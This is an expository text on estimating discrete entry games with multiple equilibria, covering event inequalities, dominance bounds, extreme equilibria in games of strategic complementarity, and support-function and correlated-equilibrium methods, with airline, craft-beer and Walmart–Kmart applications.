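If two profiles are never both equilibria at the same shock, every term that contains both is zero. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common region, so a list of overlapping pairs is enough to find the nonzero terms. The same terms recur across events, and the analyst needs to calculate each one only once. None of this helps with the six-firm event, where all of the million terms are positive.

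For that event it is better to divide the space of shocks directly. If only the number of rivals matters, each of the K firms has K thresholds, which divide its possible shocks into K + 1 intervals. Together, the firms' shocks fall into (K + 1)ᴷ cells, which gives the nine rectangles of the two-firm game, 64 cells with three firms and 117,649 with six. The set of equilibria is the same throughout a cell, and the cell's probability is a product of K differences in the distribution function. The generalised likelihood of an event is the total probability of the cells where at least one of its profiles is an equilibrium.

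The cells also give the probability of each set of equilibria, which is needed to solve the delivery problem from the proof of sufficiency. Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015), in *Combinatorial approach to inference in partially identified incomplete structural models*, solve that problem as a maximum flow, partly because even a small game with two players and three actions has 127 inequalities. They write that finding the sharp set requires simulating these probabilities, but the analyst can calculate them exactly when the shocks are independent and the regions are box-shaped.

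A flow calculation tests one parameter value at a time, whereas a solver can use a list of inequalities with formulas to find the endpoints of an interval directly. Luo and colleagues therefore prefer the list when it is manageable and other methods when it is not. In their examples, their program took at most a few seconds whenever the list had fewer than 1,000 inequalities.

They also suggest making the game smaller by assuming that there are two types of firm and that firms of the same type are identical, even in their unobserved costs. Then only the number of entrants of each type matters. With six potential entrants of each type, the list has 35 entries if every rival hurts a firm equally, and 344 if one type is hurt more by the other type than by its own. The assumption is strong, because in each market all six firms of a type must have the same unobserved costs.

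### Stopping at small events

Koh suggests another shortcut: use only events with at most k profiles. Setting k to 1 gives the single-profile bounds, and raising k can only tighten the set until it is sharp. In the two-firm game with competition, k = 2 already gives the sharp set. When four firms compete and only the number of rivals matters, setting k to 2 leaves 43 of the 95 inequalities, none with more than three terms.

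Checking pairs of profiles is enough to reject the three-firm data described earlier, in which each one-firm profile occurs in 0.200 of markets. Two such profiles can have a total probability of at most 0.368, and in those data they have 0.400. If instead each one-firm profile occurs in 0.180 of markets and each two-firm profile in about 0.152, every pair passes, since 0.360 is below 0.368. But the model cannot produce these data either, because exactly one firm enters in 0.540 of markets and the model allows at most 0.498.

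Testing only events of one or two profiles does not always improve on Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds. Their lower bound for a profile corresponds to the event that contains all the other profiles, and a list limited to pairs leaves that event out. If the one-firm profiles occurred in 0.120, 0.180 and 0.180 of markets and each two-firm profile in about 0.172, the inequality for every pair would hold, but the first profile's frequency would be below its lower bound of 0.130. An analyst who has to shorten the list should therefore keep some large events, including "exactly n firms enter" for each n when only the number of rivals matters.

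### Computing the set

With a common shock λ, the analyst can average each generalised likelihood over λ, as with the single-profile bounds. The 2022 draft instead treats the probability of each profile at each value of λ as an unknown and requires these probabilities to average to the observed ones. Both methods give the same set because a selection rule may depend on λ, but the first has far fewer unknowns.

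To find a point in the identified set, Koh searches for parameters that minimise the largest violation of any inequality. If the minimum is zero or less, those parameters are in the set, and the solver can start from them to minimise and maximise each parameter in turn, subject to all the inequalities. If the largest violation stays positive from every initial guess, the set may be empty, but this is not proof unless the problem is convex.

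The 2022 draft reports how long it took to find the intervals for all four parameters of a two-firm game, as the number of values of a market characteristic grew:

| Values of the characteristic | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-profile bounds | 0.02 s | 0.04 s | 0.17 s | 2.9 s |
| Sharp set | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 0.54 s | 7.5 s |
| Ciliberto and Tamer's procedure (extrapolated) | 11 hours | 4.4 days | 44 days | 440 days |

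Koh measured the times in the first two rows. The last row is the extrapolation described earlier, for a grid search that nobody ran. It works out to 0.38 seconds per test of one parameter value, which is slow for checking four profiles at 10,000 draws, so better code would make the gap much smaller. The first two rows are a more useful comparison, and there the sharp set takes at most about three times as long to compute as the outer set. That ratio comes from a game that needs five inequalities per market type instead of four, and it would be much higher with more firms.

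Koh also applied the five inequalities to 7,882 airline markets, treating low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the second. The model had eight payoff parameters and a common shock, which the calculation represented by 11 values. Finding both ends of each parameter's interval from four starting points required solving 64 programs, which took less than two minutes in total. After allowing for sampling error, the effect of competition is between −1.22 and −0.42 on the low-cost carriers and between −1.03 and −0.55 on the others, measured in standard deviations of the total shock. Each group therefore loses from competing with the other, but the data do not show which loses more. Koh set the scale of the common shock to 1 because the data provide little information about it, and the intervals depend on that choice.

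## Large games: dominated actions and extreme equilibria

The bounds so far compare a probability from the model with the observed frequency of an action profile. A large game has too many profiles to estimate these frequencies. If a shop can stock or leave out each of 95 beers, for example, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ profiles. The analyst can instead bound how often each player takes each action. If the players' actions reinforce each other, it is also enough to compute the smallest and largest equilibria, since all the others lie between them.

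### Bounds from dominated actions

An action is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do, and dominated if some other action is better whatever the others do. A player who understands its own payoffs always takes a dominant action and never takes a dominated one. Therefore

P(a is dominant for i) ≤ P(i plays a) ≤ P(a is undominated for i).

In the running example, with β = 0 and Δ = −2, entry is dominant for a firm with a shock above 2 and undominated for a firm with a shock above 0, so firm 1's entry rate must lie between 0.119 and 0.500. The exact range under pure equilibrium is 0.310 to 0.455, because both firms enter with probability 0.014 and firm 1 enters alone with probability 0.295 to 0.440.

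Both bounds have a logit formula when each action has its own extreme value shock. Let d(a, b) be the smallest advantage of action a over action b, before shocks, across everything the rivals might do. Action a is dominant if, for every b, the shock to b exceeds the shock to a by no more than d(a, b). The integral behind the single-profile formula then gives

P(a is dominant) = 1 / (1 + Σ_b≠a e^(−d(a, b))).

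Replacing the smallest advantage by the largest gives the probability that no other single action dominates a. With two actions and competing firms, the formulas reduce to F(β + Δ) and F(β). The two retail chains, by contrast, have three actions: no store, a discount store and a supercentre. A discount store always earns 0.4 more than a supercentre, and between 0 and 0.5 more than no store. Each chain therefore opens a discount store with probability between 1/(1 + e⁰ + e^−0.4) = 0.374 and 1/(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−0.4) = 0.439.

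If every rival's entry lowers a firm's profit, the firm earns least from entering when all rivals enter and most when none do. The analyst then needs only two payoff calculations per firm, however many rivals there are.

The dominance bounds also rest on weak assumptions. In the running example, firm 1 enters in 0.372 of markets if the firms always randomise in the central cell, and in 0.337 if each firm sees only its own shock. Both rates lie within the dominance bounds, whereas the single-profile bounds rule out the true payoffs when firms randomise.

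Dominance bounds are less precise, especially about the effect of competition. Suppose the analyst knows that β = 0 and observes firm 1 entering in 0.382 of markets. The lower bound requires F(Δ₁) ≤ 0.382, so Δ₁ is at most −0.48, but nothing limits how negative it can be, whereas the single-profile bounds put it between −2.87 and −1.02. More variation in market characteristics would not help, because Δ₁ appears only in the lower bound, which goes to zero as competition gets stronger. An analyst who uses dominance bounds therefore has to measure the effect of competition some other way. If Δ₁ = −2 is known, the same entry rate puts β₁ between −0.48 and 1.52, an interval as wide as the size of the competitive effect.

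Koh notes that, in general, neither the dominance bounds nor the single-profile bounds imply the other. With two firms and two actions, the single-profile bounds do imply the dominance bounds. Adding the bounds for the two profiles in which firm 1 enters gives at most F(β₁), because firm 2's two choice probabilities against an entrant sum to one. With three firms, the corresponding probabilities for firms 2 and 3 can sum to more than one, because those two firms may have several equilibria. Suppose firms 2 and 3 play the running example, and firm 1 has β₁ = 0 and neither affects them nor is affected by them. Both dominance bounds on firm 1's entry rate then equal 0.5, but the single-profile bounds allow any rate from 0.43 to 0.57.

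### Which beers to sell, and a merger

Fan and Yang (2024), in *Estimating Discrete Games with Many Firms and Many Decisions*, use dominance bounds to study the market for craft beer in California. Each firm decides, for each of its beers, whether to sell it in a given market. Let gⱼ be the variable profit that beer j adds for its owner, given everything else on the shelf, and let its fixed cost be cⱼ plus a shock that only the firms observe. If gⱼ exceeds the fixed cost whatever else is on sale, the firm sells the beer, and if it never does, the firm leaves it out. With G as the distribution function of the cost shock,

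G(min gⱼ − cⱼ) ≤ P(beer j is on sale) ≤ G(max gⱼ − cⱼ).

The minimum and maximum run over every combination of the other beers, including the owner's other beers. Since beers are substitutes, Fan and Yang compute the minimum with all the others on sale and the maximum with none on sale. This shortcut is exact in simple entry games but not guaranteed to be exact in their model of demand and pricing. They checked it in 100 markets by trying every combination of up to ten beers, and it always gave the true minimum and maximum.

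They estimate gⱼ before using the bounds. They estimate consumer demand from sales data and a panel of household purchases, then infer marginal costs by assuming that firms set profit-maximising prices. Demand and marginal costs together determine how much each beer would earn against any set of competitors, so the dominance bounds are needed only for the fixed costs.

In simulated entry games, Fan and Yang timed one evaluation of the statistic that decides whether a parameter value belongs in the confidence set:

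| Potential entrants | Dominance bounds | Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 s | 0.34 s |
| 4 | 0.022 s | 1.9 s |
| 6 | 0.021 s | 22 s |
| 8 | 0.126 s | 1,460 s |

In the simulations, the dominance bounds also failed to reject wrong parameter values more often than Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds did, and more often still as the number of firms or the strength of competition increased. But the simulations compared precision only in games with up to four firms, which leaves out the games where only the dominance bounds are practical. Fan and Yang expect the loss of precision to grow slowly as firms are added, because a third competitor usually reduces profits by less than the second did.

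The method can also allow for correlated shocks by bounding how often two products appear together. At the running example's payoffs, such a bound rules out identical shocks, because identical shocks would make the two firms enter together far more often than they do in the data.

The application covers 95 craft beers in 149 markets in 2016, where a market is one retailer in one county. The bounds are fairly tight. For half of the 14,155 combinations of beer and market, the smallest profit a beer could add is at least 70 per cent of the largest. Drinkers who give up one craft beer seldom switch to another, so a beer's profit depends little on what else is on the shelf. The estimated fixed cost of selling a beer for a year is between $427 and $722 in small markets and between $2,028 and $2,454 in large ones. This cost is $255 to $584 higher for beers from independent craft breweries.

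Fan and Yang then simulated a merger in which the largest brewer buys three large craft breweries. In one version the acquired beers keep their fixed costs, and in the other they lose the extra cost that independent breweries bear. The table gives the changes in thousands of dollars, summed over all markets.

| | Fixed costs unchanged | Fixed costs fall |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | −1,075 to −233 | −670 to −152 |
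| Part due to the change in variety | −91 to 112 | 6 to 566 |
| Craft beer profits | 33 to 295 | 25 to 286 |
| Total surplus | −780 to −200 | −402 to −31 |

In the simulation, consumers lose from the merger even though new firms enter, which merging parties often argue will restore competition. The new firms typically enter with one beer each, and existing rivals add beers in larger markets. If fixed costs stay the same, the merged firm drops some beers, and variety could rise or fall overall. If fixed costs fall, the merged firm adds beers, but fewer new firms enter. In both cases, the gains from entry and variety do not make up for higher prices.

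These ranges are probably too narrow. Fan and Yang computed them at ten parameter values drawn from the confidence set, and the extremes over ten points generally fall short of the extremes over the whole set. They also searched for each post-merger equilibrium by adding or dropping one beer at a time. Two starting points led to the same outcome, which is reassuring but does not rule out other equilibria. The loss of consumer surplus is large enough that wider ranges would probably not reverse it, but the total loss of $31,000 at the favourable end is close to zero.

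The results also depend on the assumption that firms do not know a beer's temporary demand shocks when they choose what to sell. Aguirregabiria, Iaria and Sokullu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit*, criticise assumptions of this kind, since firms tend to enter where they expect strong demand. When they corrected for this in airline data, they estimated more elastic demand and less market power. If the same were true of beer, Fan and Yang's estimates of variable profits and fixed costs would both be too high. Fan and Yang defend the assumption on the grounds that the product, market and month effects in their model, along with the other observed variables, explain over 90 per cent of the variation in demand, which leaves little unexplained variation that firms could know in advance.

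### When players' actions reinforce each other

In games of strategic complementarities, an action becomes more attractive to each player when others take it. For example, a shop may open on a street because other shops draw customers there, or people may join a network because others have. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a review of the field, traces the mathematics to Topkis's work in the late 1970s and its development for economics to Vives and to Milgrom and Roberts.

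Suppose three firms each earn −1 + 2n + ε from entering, where n is the number of rivals that enter, and their shocks are 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5. If we start with everyone out and let each firm respond to the others' current actions, firm 1 enters because it earns 0.5 alone. Firm 2 then earns 0.5 from entering, and once both are in, so does firm 3. If we start with everyone in, nobody leaves. Both procedures end with all three firms in, so that is the only equilibrium. If firm 1's shock were 0.5 instead, no firm would enter an empty market, but all three would stay in a full one, so the smallest equilibrium would have no firms and the largest would have three.

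Every other equilibrium lies between these two. The profile with everyone in contains all the entrants in any equilibrium y. Since firms are keener to enter when more rivals do, each entrant in y also wants to enter against this larger profile, so no round removes it. Firms only leave, so the procedure eventually stops at a profile that no firm wants to change. That profile is an equilibrium and contains every other. The same argument in reverse shows that starting with everyone out leads to an equilibrium contained in every other. With 20 firms there are 1,048,576 profiles, but each procedure takes at most 21 rounds of 20 comparisons.

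In the earlier example of two firms with logistic shocks, suppose β = −1 and Δ = +2. A firm enters alone if its shock is above 1, and enters alongside a rival if its shock is above −1. When both shocks lie between −1 and 1, which has probability 0.214, it is an equilibrium for both firms to enter and also for neither to enter. In the largest equilibrium, both firms enter with probability 0.534 and exactly one does with probability 0.145, so the expected number of entrants is 1.21. In the smallest, both enter with probability 0.321 and exactly one does with probability 0.145, so the expected number is 0.79. A selection rule can choose either equilibrium or mix them, so the expected number of entrants can be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.21.

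These calculations can also be used to test payoffs against data. For any event that still holds when more firms enter, such as "at least ten firms enter", the generalised likelihood is the probability that the largest equilibrium belongs to the event. For any event that still holds when firms leave, it is the probability that the smallest equilibrium belongs to the event. The inequalities for these events can therefore be checked without listing every equilibrium, though on their own they generally give an outer set.

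Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that the limits are the same for pure equilibria, correlated equilibria, and any play consistent with firms being rational and knowing that the others are too. The expected number of entrants would therefore stay between 0.79 and 1.21 even if the firms randomised.

The first round of this procedure gives the dominance bounds. If the procedure starts from an empty market, a firm enters in the first round exactly when entry is dominant, and if it starts from a full market, a firm stays in exactly when entry is undominated. In the example, the bounds on each firm's entry rate are 0.269 and 0.731 after the first round, and 0.393 and 0.607 after the final round.

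Repeating the argument can also help when firms compete. In the running example, firm 1 with a shock between 0 and 2 can work out that a rival will stay out if its shock is below 0 and enter if its shock is above 2. This second step narrows the range for firm 1's entry rate from between 0.119 and 0.500 to the exact range, 0.310 to 0.455. Unlike the first step, it requires the firms to know each other's shocks.

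### When the two equilibria bound welfare

If a measure of welfare never falls when another firm enters, it is highest in the largest equilibrium and lowest in the smallest. These bounds are exact because a selection rule could always pick the largest equilibrium or always pick the smallest. The firms' joint profit is also highest in the largest equilibrium and lowest in the smallest when each firm gains from the others' presence. Firms that enter in a smaller equilibrium earn at least as much in a larger one, and the additional firms enter because they gain from doing so. In the example, expected joint profit ranges from 1.66 to 2.09.

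The result can fail when entry has a cost that the firms ignore. Suppose the town pays 1 to connect each entering firm to the road, and welfare is joint profit minus this cost. The largest and smallest equilibria then both give expected welfare of 0.875, so comparing only these two would suggest that selection does not matter. But when both shocks lie between −1 and 1, having both firms enter instead of neither changes welfare by ε₁ + ε₂, which may be positive or negative. A rule that selects entry only when this sum is positive gives 0.944, and the opposite rule gives 0.806. With two firms, both equilibria are easy to check at every shock, but with many firms the best or worst equilibrium could lie anywhere between the largest and smallest.

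### Two rival chains

Competing firms make entry less attractive to each other, so the procedure does not apply to them directly. Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, adapted it to two rivals, Walmart and Kmart, which each chose which of 2,065 small and medium-sized American counties to open stores in. Each chain's stores helped its other stores within about 50 miles, for example by sharing delivery and advertising costs, so the counties could not be studied separately. A single chain had 2²⁰⁶⁵ possible plans, a number with more than 600 digits.

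Jia first solved one chain's problem with the rival's stores fixed. In the best plan, the chain has a store in county m exactly when

Xₘ + 2δ Σ_l≠m D_l / Z_ml ≥ 0,

where Xₘ is the store's own profitability, D_l is 1 if the chain has a store in county l, and Z_ml is the distance between the counties. The parameter δ measures how much nearby stores help, and the factor 2 is there because each store both gives and receives this help. More stores elsewhere make another store more attractive, so a chain's own counties behave like the firms in a game of complementarities. Starting from stores everywhere and from stores nowhere gives an upper and a lower limit on the best plan, and the computer then compares the plans in between.

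To handle the rivalry, Jia reversed the order of Kmart's plans, so that a higher plan means fewer stores. When Walmart opens more stores, Kmart wants fewer, which now counts as a higher plan. A higher plan by either chain therefore makes the other want a higher plan, and the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. The computer starts with no Walmart stores, finds Kmart's best plan, then Walmart's best response, and repeats until neither plan changes. Along the way, Walmart's set of counties only grows and Kmart's only shrinks.

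The result is the most profitable equilibrium for Kmart, because it has the fewest Walmart stores of any equilibrium and Kmart's profit falls as Walmart adds stores. Starting with no Kmart stores gives the most profitable equilibrium for Walmart. In the running example, with both shocks equal to 1, the two starting points give (1,0) and (0,1).

At Jia's baseline estimates for 1988, the equilibrium best for Kmart had 437 Kmart stores and 651 Walmart stores, and the one best for Walmart had 413 and 680. The two differed in only 1.4 per cent of counties, and since every other equilibrium lies between them, no pair could differ by more. Jia took this as evidence that multiplicity mattered little, and found similar estimates when assuming the equilibrium best for Kmart, the one best for Walmart, or one that favoured each chain in its home region.

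This is weaker than a result for the identified set. Each estimate assumes one selection rule for the whole country, and similar answers under three rules do not show that every rule would give a similar answer. Jia considered methods that allow any rule but found them too slow. One estimation took over a day, and the 300 repetitions needed to measure sampling error would have taken about a year. Jia also took the chains' stores in large cities as given, and multiple equilibria could be more common there.

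The method breaks down if δ is negative, as it would be if a chain's stores took customers from each other across county lines. It can handle several stores per county, and the computation grows only in proportion to that number. It can also handle small local shops, because Jia assumed that they respond after the chains have chosen. The number of shops is then a function of the chains' plans, so only the two chains choose strategically at the same time.

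### Why three rivals are different

With three competing chains, reversing one chain's order makes it a complement to each of the other two, but those two still compete with each other. Reversing a second chain's order doesn't solve this, because two chains with the same order are substitutes, and at least two of the three always have the same order. Reversing orders works for more than two players only if they can be split into two groups, with each player competing only with players in the other group. Four firms in a circle, each competing only with its neighbours, can be split this way, but three cannot.

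The iteration is then no longer useful. Suppose three firms have the payoffs of the running example, each losing 2 for every rival that enters, and all three shocks equal 1. Every firm wants to enter if no rival does and to stay out if both rivals enter, so the procedure alternates forever between an empty market and a full one. It bounds the number of entrants only between zero and three, even though exactly one firm enters in every pure equilibrium.

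Jia could leave out Target, the third-largest discount chain, because it had fewer than 20 stores on average in the counties studied. Where a third rival matters, the analyst can use inequalities that only require each chain's observed network to be more profitable than some alternatives, such as one with a store closed or moved. *Estimating Network Economies in Retail Chains* applies this approach to Walmart, Kmart and Target, and allows any number of rivals and of stores per location. It finds that Kmart and Target benefit most from having their stores close together, while Walmart's advantage is less local. But Fan and Yang point out that such methods typically do not estimate the distribution of the shocks, which the analyst needs to simulate how firms would respond to a merger or a subsidy.

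## Randomised and correlated play

Event inequalities give the exact identified set only when firms play pure equilibria. In the running example, with β = 0 and Δ = −2 for both firms, the central cell also has a mixed equilibrium, in which firm 1 enters with probability ε₂/2 and firm 2 with probability ε₁/2. Allowing mixed equilibria helps because a finite game always has a Nash equilibrium once players can randomise, so payoffs without a pure equilibrium are no longer excluded automatically. But the analyst then needs more inequalities than there are events.

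### What the event inequalities miss

The generalised likelihood extends easily to mixed equilibria. At each shock, the selection rule picks the equilibrium that gives the event its highest probability, and the generalised likelihood is the average of these probabilities over the shocks. If the firms always randomise in the central cell, the market is empty with probability 0.250 + 0.047 = 0.297 and full with probability 0.014 + 0.027 = 0.041. These are the largest probabilities the model allows for the two outcomes.

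Suppose that in the data 0.297 of markets are empty, both firms enter in 0.014, and each firm enters alone in half of the rest. All 14 event inequalities hold, but no selection rule can produce these data. For that many markets to be empty, the firms would always have to randomise in the central cell, and then both would enter in 0.041 of markets, not 0.014. The inequalities can all hold because each is checked under the selection rule that best suits its own event, and here two events need opposite rules.

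A weighted combination of outcomes exposes the conflict. Give an empty market a score of 1, a full market −1 and any other market 0. The average score in the data is 0.297 − 0.014 = 0.283. In the central cell, the pure equilibria score 0 and the mixed equilibrium has an expected score of

(1 − ε₁/2)(1 − ε₂/2) − (ε₁/2)(ε₂/2) = 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂)/2.

The rule with the highest average score therefore randomises only where the two shocks sum to less than 2. Its average score is 0.271, less than 0.283, so the data rule out these payoffs.

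### The support-function criterion

Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, turned this idea into a complete test by considering every possible list of scores. Let Q_θ(x, ε) be the set of outcome distributions at a given shock, one for each equilibrium. In most of the nine rectangles, this set contains a single distribution, which puts all its weight on one profile. In the central cell it contains three: (1,0) for certain, (0,1) for certain, and the four probabilities from the mixed equilibrium.

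A selection rule assigns one element of Q_θ(x, ε) to each shock ε, and averaging these elements over the shocks gives one prediction for the observed choice probabilities. The set of all such averages is called the Aumann expectation of Q_θ. A parameter value belongs to the identified set exactly when the observed probabilities lie in this set for every x.

The set of averages is convex, and a point lies outside a closed convex set exactly when some flat surface separates the two. Each list of scores u defines the direction of one such surface. The criterion is therefore

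max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of { Σ_y u_y φ(y | x) − E_θ[ h(Q_θ(x, ε), u) | x ] } = 0 for every x,

where

h(Q, u) = max over q in Q of Σ_y u_y q(y).

The score of profile y is u_y, and ‖u‖ ≤ 1 means that the squared scores sum to at most 1, which only fixes the scale. The first term in the braces is the average score in the data. The support function h gives the highest expected score of any equilibrium at a given shock, and E_θ averages it over the shocks. The maximum is never negative because setting every score to zero makes the expression zero. If the maximum is positive, the data have a higher average score than any selection rule can produce.

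The selection rule disappears because an unrestricted rule can choose separately at each shock. The highest average score over all rules is therefore the average of the highest score at each shock. The expression in braces is concave in u, so a standard convex solver finds its maximum.

Under pure play, the criterion reduces to the event inequalities. If u is 1 for the profiles in an event A and 0 for the others, then h is 1 when some profile in A is an equilibrium and 0 otherwise. The average of h is therefore L_θ(A | x), and the inequality becomes φ(A | x) ≤ L_θ(A | x).

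Other scores add no restrictions when equilibria are pure. Suppose (1,0) scores 1, (1,1) scores 3 and the other two profiles score 0. The highest score in a set of pure equilibria is then 1 if the set contains a profile that scores at least 1, plus 2 if it contains one that scores 3. Its average is therefore the generalised likelihood of the event {(1,0), (1,1)} plus twice that of {(1,1)}, so the inequality for u is a weighted sum of event inequalities. The same decomposition works for any scores, because adding a constant to make them all non-negative changes both sides of the inequality equally. It fails for mixed equilibria because the equilibrium most likely to score at least 1 may not be the one most likely to score 3.

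In general, no finite list of scores can replace the maximisation. *Supplemental to "Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions"* (2011) explains that the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium change continuously with the shocks, so the set of averages can have a curved boundary and infinitely many extreme points. Still, the maximisation takes little computing time. The supplement reports testing a million parameter values in under a minute for a four-firm game with pure equilibria and only two shocks per market.

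**The method removes the selection rule but still requires finding every equilibrium, including mixed ones, at every simulated shock.** Beresteanu and colleagues find them with Gambit, a program for solving games, and acknowledge that the computation grows quickly with the number of players and actions. The method also tests only one parameter value at a time. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) criticises it for giving neither a searchable description of the identified set nor an efficient way to find a point in it.

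With two firms, Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds on single profiles are exact under pure play, but the sharp set can be much smaller than the set from those bounds when firms randomise. Beresteanu and colleagues simulated 360 versions of a two-firm game with mixed equilibria. The sharp set was between 20 and 97 per cent smaller, and at least 25 per cent smaller in 94 per cent of the versions.

In the running data, if the analyst knows that β = 0 and that both firms have the same Δ, but allows them to randomise, the bounds on single profiles put Δ between −5.6 and −2. The sharp set contains only −2. The model matches the observed frequency of empty markets, 0.250, without randomisation. Any randomisation would raise its prediction, so the data rule it out.

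### Keeping the selection rule as an unknown

Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference in Models*, instead add the selection rule to the unknowns. In the entry game, they number the three equilibria of the central cell, and a selector s, equal to 1, 2 or 3, determines which one the firms play. The unknown is the joint distribution γ of the shocks and the selector.

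This works because everything the model requires is linear in γ. The shocks must have their assumed distribution, which fixes some totals of γ, and the predicted frequency of each profile is an average over γ. Botosaru and colleagues measure the distance between model and data by

T(θ) = max over t, min over γ of { Σ_y t(y) φ(y) − Σ_y t(y) P_γ(y) },

where each score t(y) is between 0 and 1 and P_γ(y) is the probability of profile y under γ. T(θ) is the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move between profiles to turn the observed distribution into one the model can produce, or can approach as closely as one likes. It is zero exactly on the identified set.

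In the entry game, they prove that this set equals the one Beresteanu and colleagues define. With an unrestricted selector, the best γ puts all its weight on the highest-scoring equilibrium at each shock, which gives the support function again. The two criteria differ only in how they scale the scores.

Keeping γ lets the analyst restrict it. The support-function method relies on unrestricted selection, because a restriction can make the set of averages non-convex. Botosaru and colleagues can impose any restriction that is linear in γ, such as equal treatment of the two pure equilibria or a selector that is independent of the shocks. In the running example, randomising adds 0.047 to the probability of an empty market and 0.027 to that of a full one. Under independence, the excess of the empty-market probability over 0.250 must therefore always be 1.75 times the excess of the full-market probability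 over 0.014.

The remaining difficulty is that γ has infinitely many unknowns when the shocks are continuous. The general method starts with a finite list of values for the unobserved variables and a finite set of the model's restrictions, which gives a finite linear program. The analyst then turns its value into two bounds on T(θ):

- A shorter list gives γ fewer options, so the program's value is at least T(θ), provided its solution also satisfies the restrictions left out.
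- The program's solution must satisfy one inequality at each value of the unobserved variables, but the program has checked only the values on its list. Subtracting a bound on the worst violation elsewhere gives a lower bound on T(θ).

An upper bound of zero proves that θ is in the set, and a positive lower bound proves that it is not. If neither holds, the analyst adds a value at which the inequality fails and solves again. This is not guaranteed to settle every case, but the bounds are valid at each step, so the analyst can report θ as undecided. In an example about repeated yes-or-no choices, eight rounds were enough to place two coefficients 0.00016 apart on opposite sides of the boundary. Testing one value took about ten milliseconds. The same programs support a bootstrap for sampled data.

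These guarantees do not carry over directly to the entry game, because they require a finite list of shocks and the game's shocks are continuously distributed. Botosaru and colleagues instead solve for the selector by hand and replace the shock distribution with a grid, which can approximate T(θ) to any desired accuracy. An analyst can bound the grid's error because, within a small rectangle of shocks, the expected score of the mixed equilibrium is highest and lowest at the corners. Like the support-function method, this approach requires a list of the equilibria at each shock.

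### Correlated equilibrium as a linear program

Correlated equilibrium removes that requirement. Its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so the analyst can impose them without finding any equilibrium.

Take the draw in which both shocks equal 1, so that a firm earns 1 from entering alone and −1 from entering together with its rival. Let p(y) be the probability that the recommendations are y. Firm 1 follows its recommendations if

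p(1,0) · 1 + p(1,1) · (−1) ≥ 0 when it is told to enter, and

p(0,0) · 1 + p(0,1) · (−1) ≤ 0 when it is told to stay out.

The conditions for firm 1 and the matching conditions for firm 2 imply that each outcome with exactly one firm in the market is at least as likely as the outcome with neither firm and at least as likely as the outcome with both.

Joint entry is therefore most likely when the market is never empty and the other three profiles are equally likely. Joint entry then has probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A firm told to enter expects its rival to enter half the time and so expects to earn 0, as in the mixed equilibrium. Firms that randomise independently leave the market empty a quarter of the time, which private recommendations can avoid.

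Total profit is p(1,0) + p(0,1) − 2 · p(1,1). It is at most 1, which happens when there is always exactly one entrant. It is at least 0, because neither one-firm profile can be less likely than joint entry. Total profit is 1 in the pure Nash equilibria and 0 in the mixed one, so correlation widens the range of behaviour here but not the range of total profit.

Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) prove in *Extreme Equilibria* that, in almost all games, a Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise is not a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. For players with two actions each, a counting argument shows why. With n players there are at most 2n incentive constraints, so a corner gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 action profiles. If all n players randomise, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. With three players, that is eight profiles, one more than a corner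 allows. A linear objective with a single best point, such as total profit in most games, reaches its maximum at a corner, so some other correlated equilibrium does better than the mixed Nash equilibrium.

To test a parameter value against data, give each simulated shock ε_r its own unknown distribution p_r and require that:

1. the probabilities p_r(y) are non-negative and sum to 1 at each shock;
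2. for every player i, every recommended action yᵢ and every alternative a, the sum over the rivals' actions of p_r(y) times player i's gain from playing yᵢ instead of a is at least 0;
3. the average of p_r(y) over the shocks equals φ(y | x) for every profile.

The parameter value passes if this linear program has a solution. The distributions p_r also replace a selection rule, since any mixture of correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. In Ciliberto and Tamer's six-player airline game, each shock would add 64 unknowns and 12 incentive constraints.

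The number of unknowns still doubles with each added player, and a search over θ is still necessary because θ multiplies p_r in the incentive constraints. The third condition also needs some tolerance for simulation error.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the identified set under correlated equilibrium contains the sharp set for Nash play, mixed equilibria included. An analyst who assumes Nash play can therefore use it as an outer set. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, credit Yang (2009) with using correlated equilibrium this way to simplify computation.

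### When firms may not know each other's payoffs

Correlated equilibrium in this form still assumes that each firm knows its rivals' shocks. If each firm instead sees only its own shock in the running example, both firms enter in 11.4 per cent of markets and neither enters in 43.9 per cent, as shown earlier. At the same payoffs, correlated play under complete information allows both to enter in at most 4.7 per cent of markets and neither to enter in at most 30.3 per cent. An analyst who assumed complete information would therefore reject the true payoffs even after allowing for every kind of correlated play.

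Magnolfi and Roncoroni avoid this by assuming only that each firm knows at least its own payoffs and the distribution of its rivals' payoffs. A firm may know more, and what it knows may differ across firms and markets. They use Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept due to the game theorists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. It is a joint distribution of shocks and recommended profiles that satisfies two conditions. The shocks must have their assumed distribution, and each firm must want to follow its recommendation given its own shock and the recommendation itself. In the entry game, the second condition for firm 1 is

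E[ε₁ + Δ · y₂ | ε₁, y₁ = 1] ≥ 0 and E[ε₁ + Δ · y₂ | ε₁, y₁ = 0] ≤ 0.

The expectation averages over both the rival's action and its shock. Under complete information, the inequality must hold at each value of the rival's shock. Requiring it to hold only on average is weaker, so the Bayes version allows more behaviour.

Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every outcome that could arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium (the usual equilibrium concept when players have private information) under any information the firms might have beyond an assumed minimum. The analyst therefore does not have to choose between complete and private information. The set of equilibria is convex, so the analyst does not need to model equilibrium selection. With finitely many shock values, testing whether a parameter value belongs to the identified set is a linear program.

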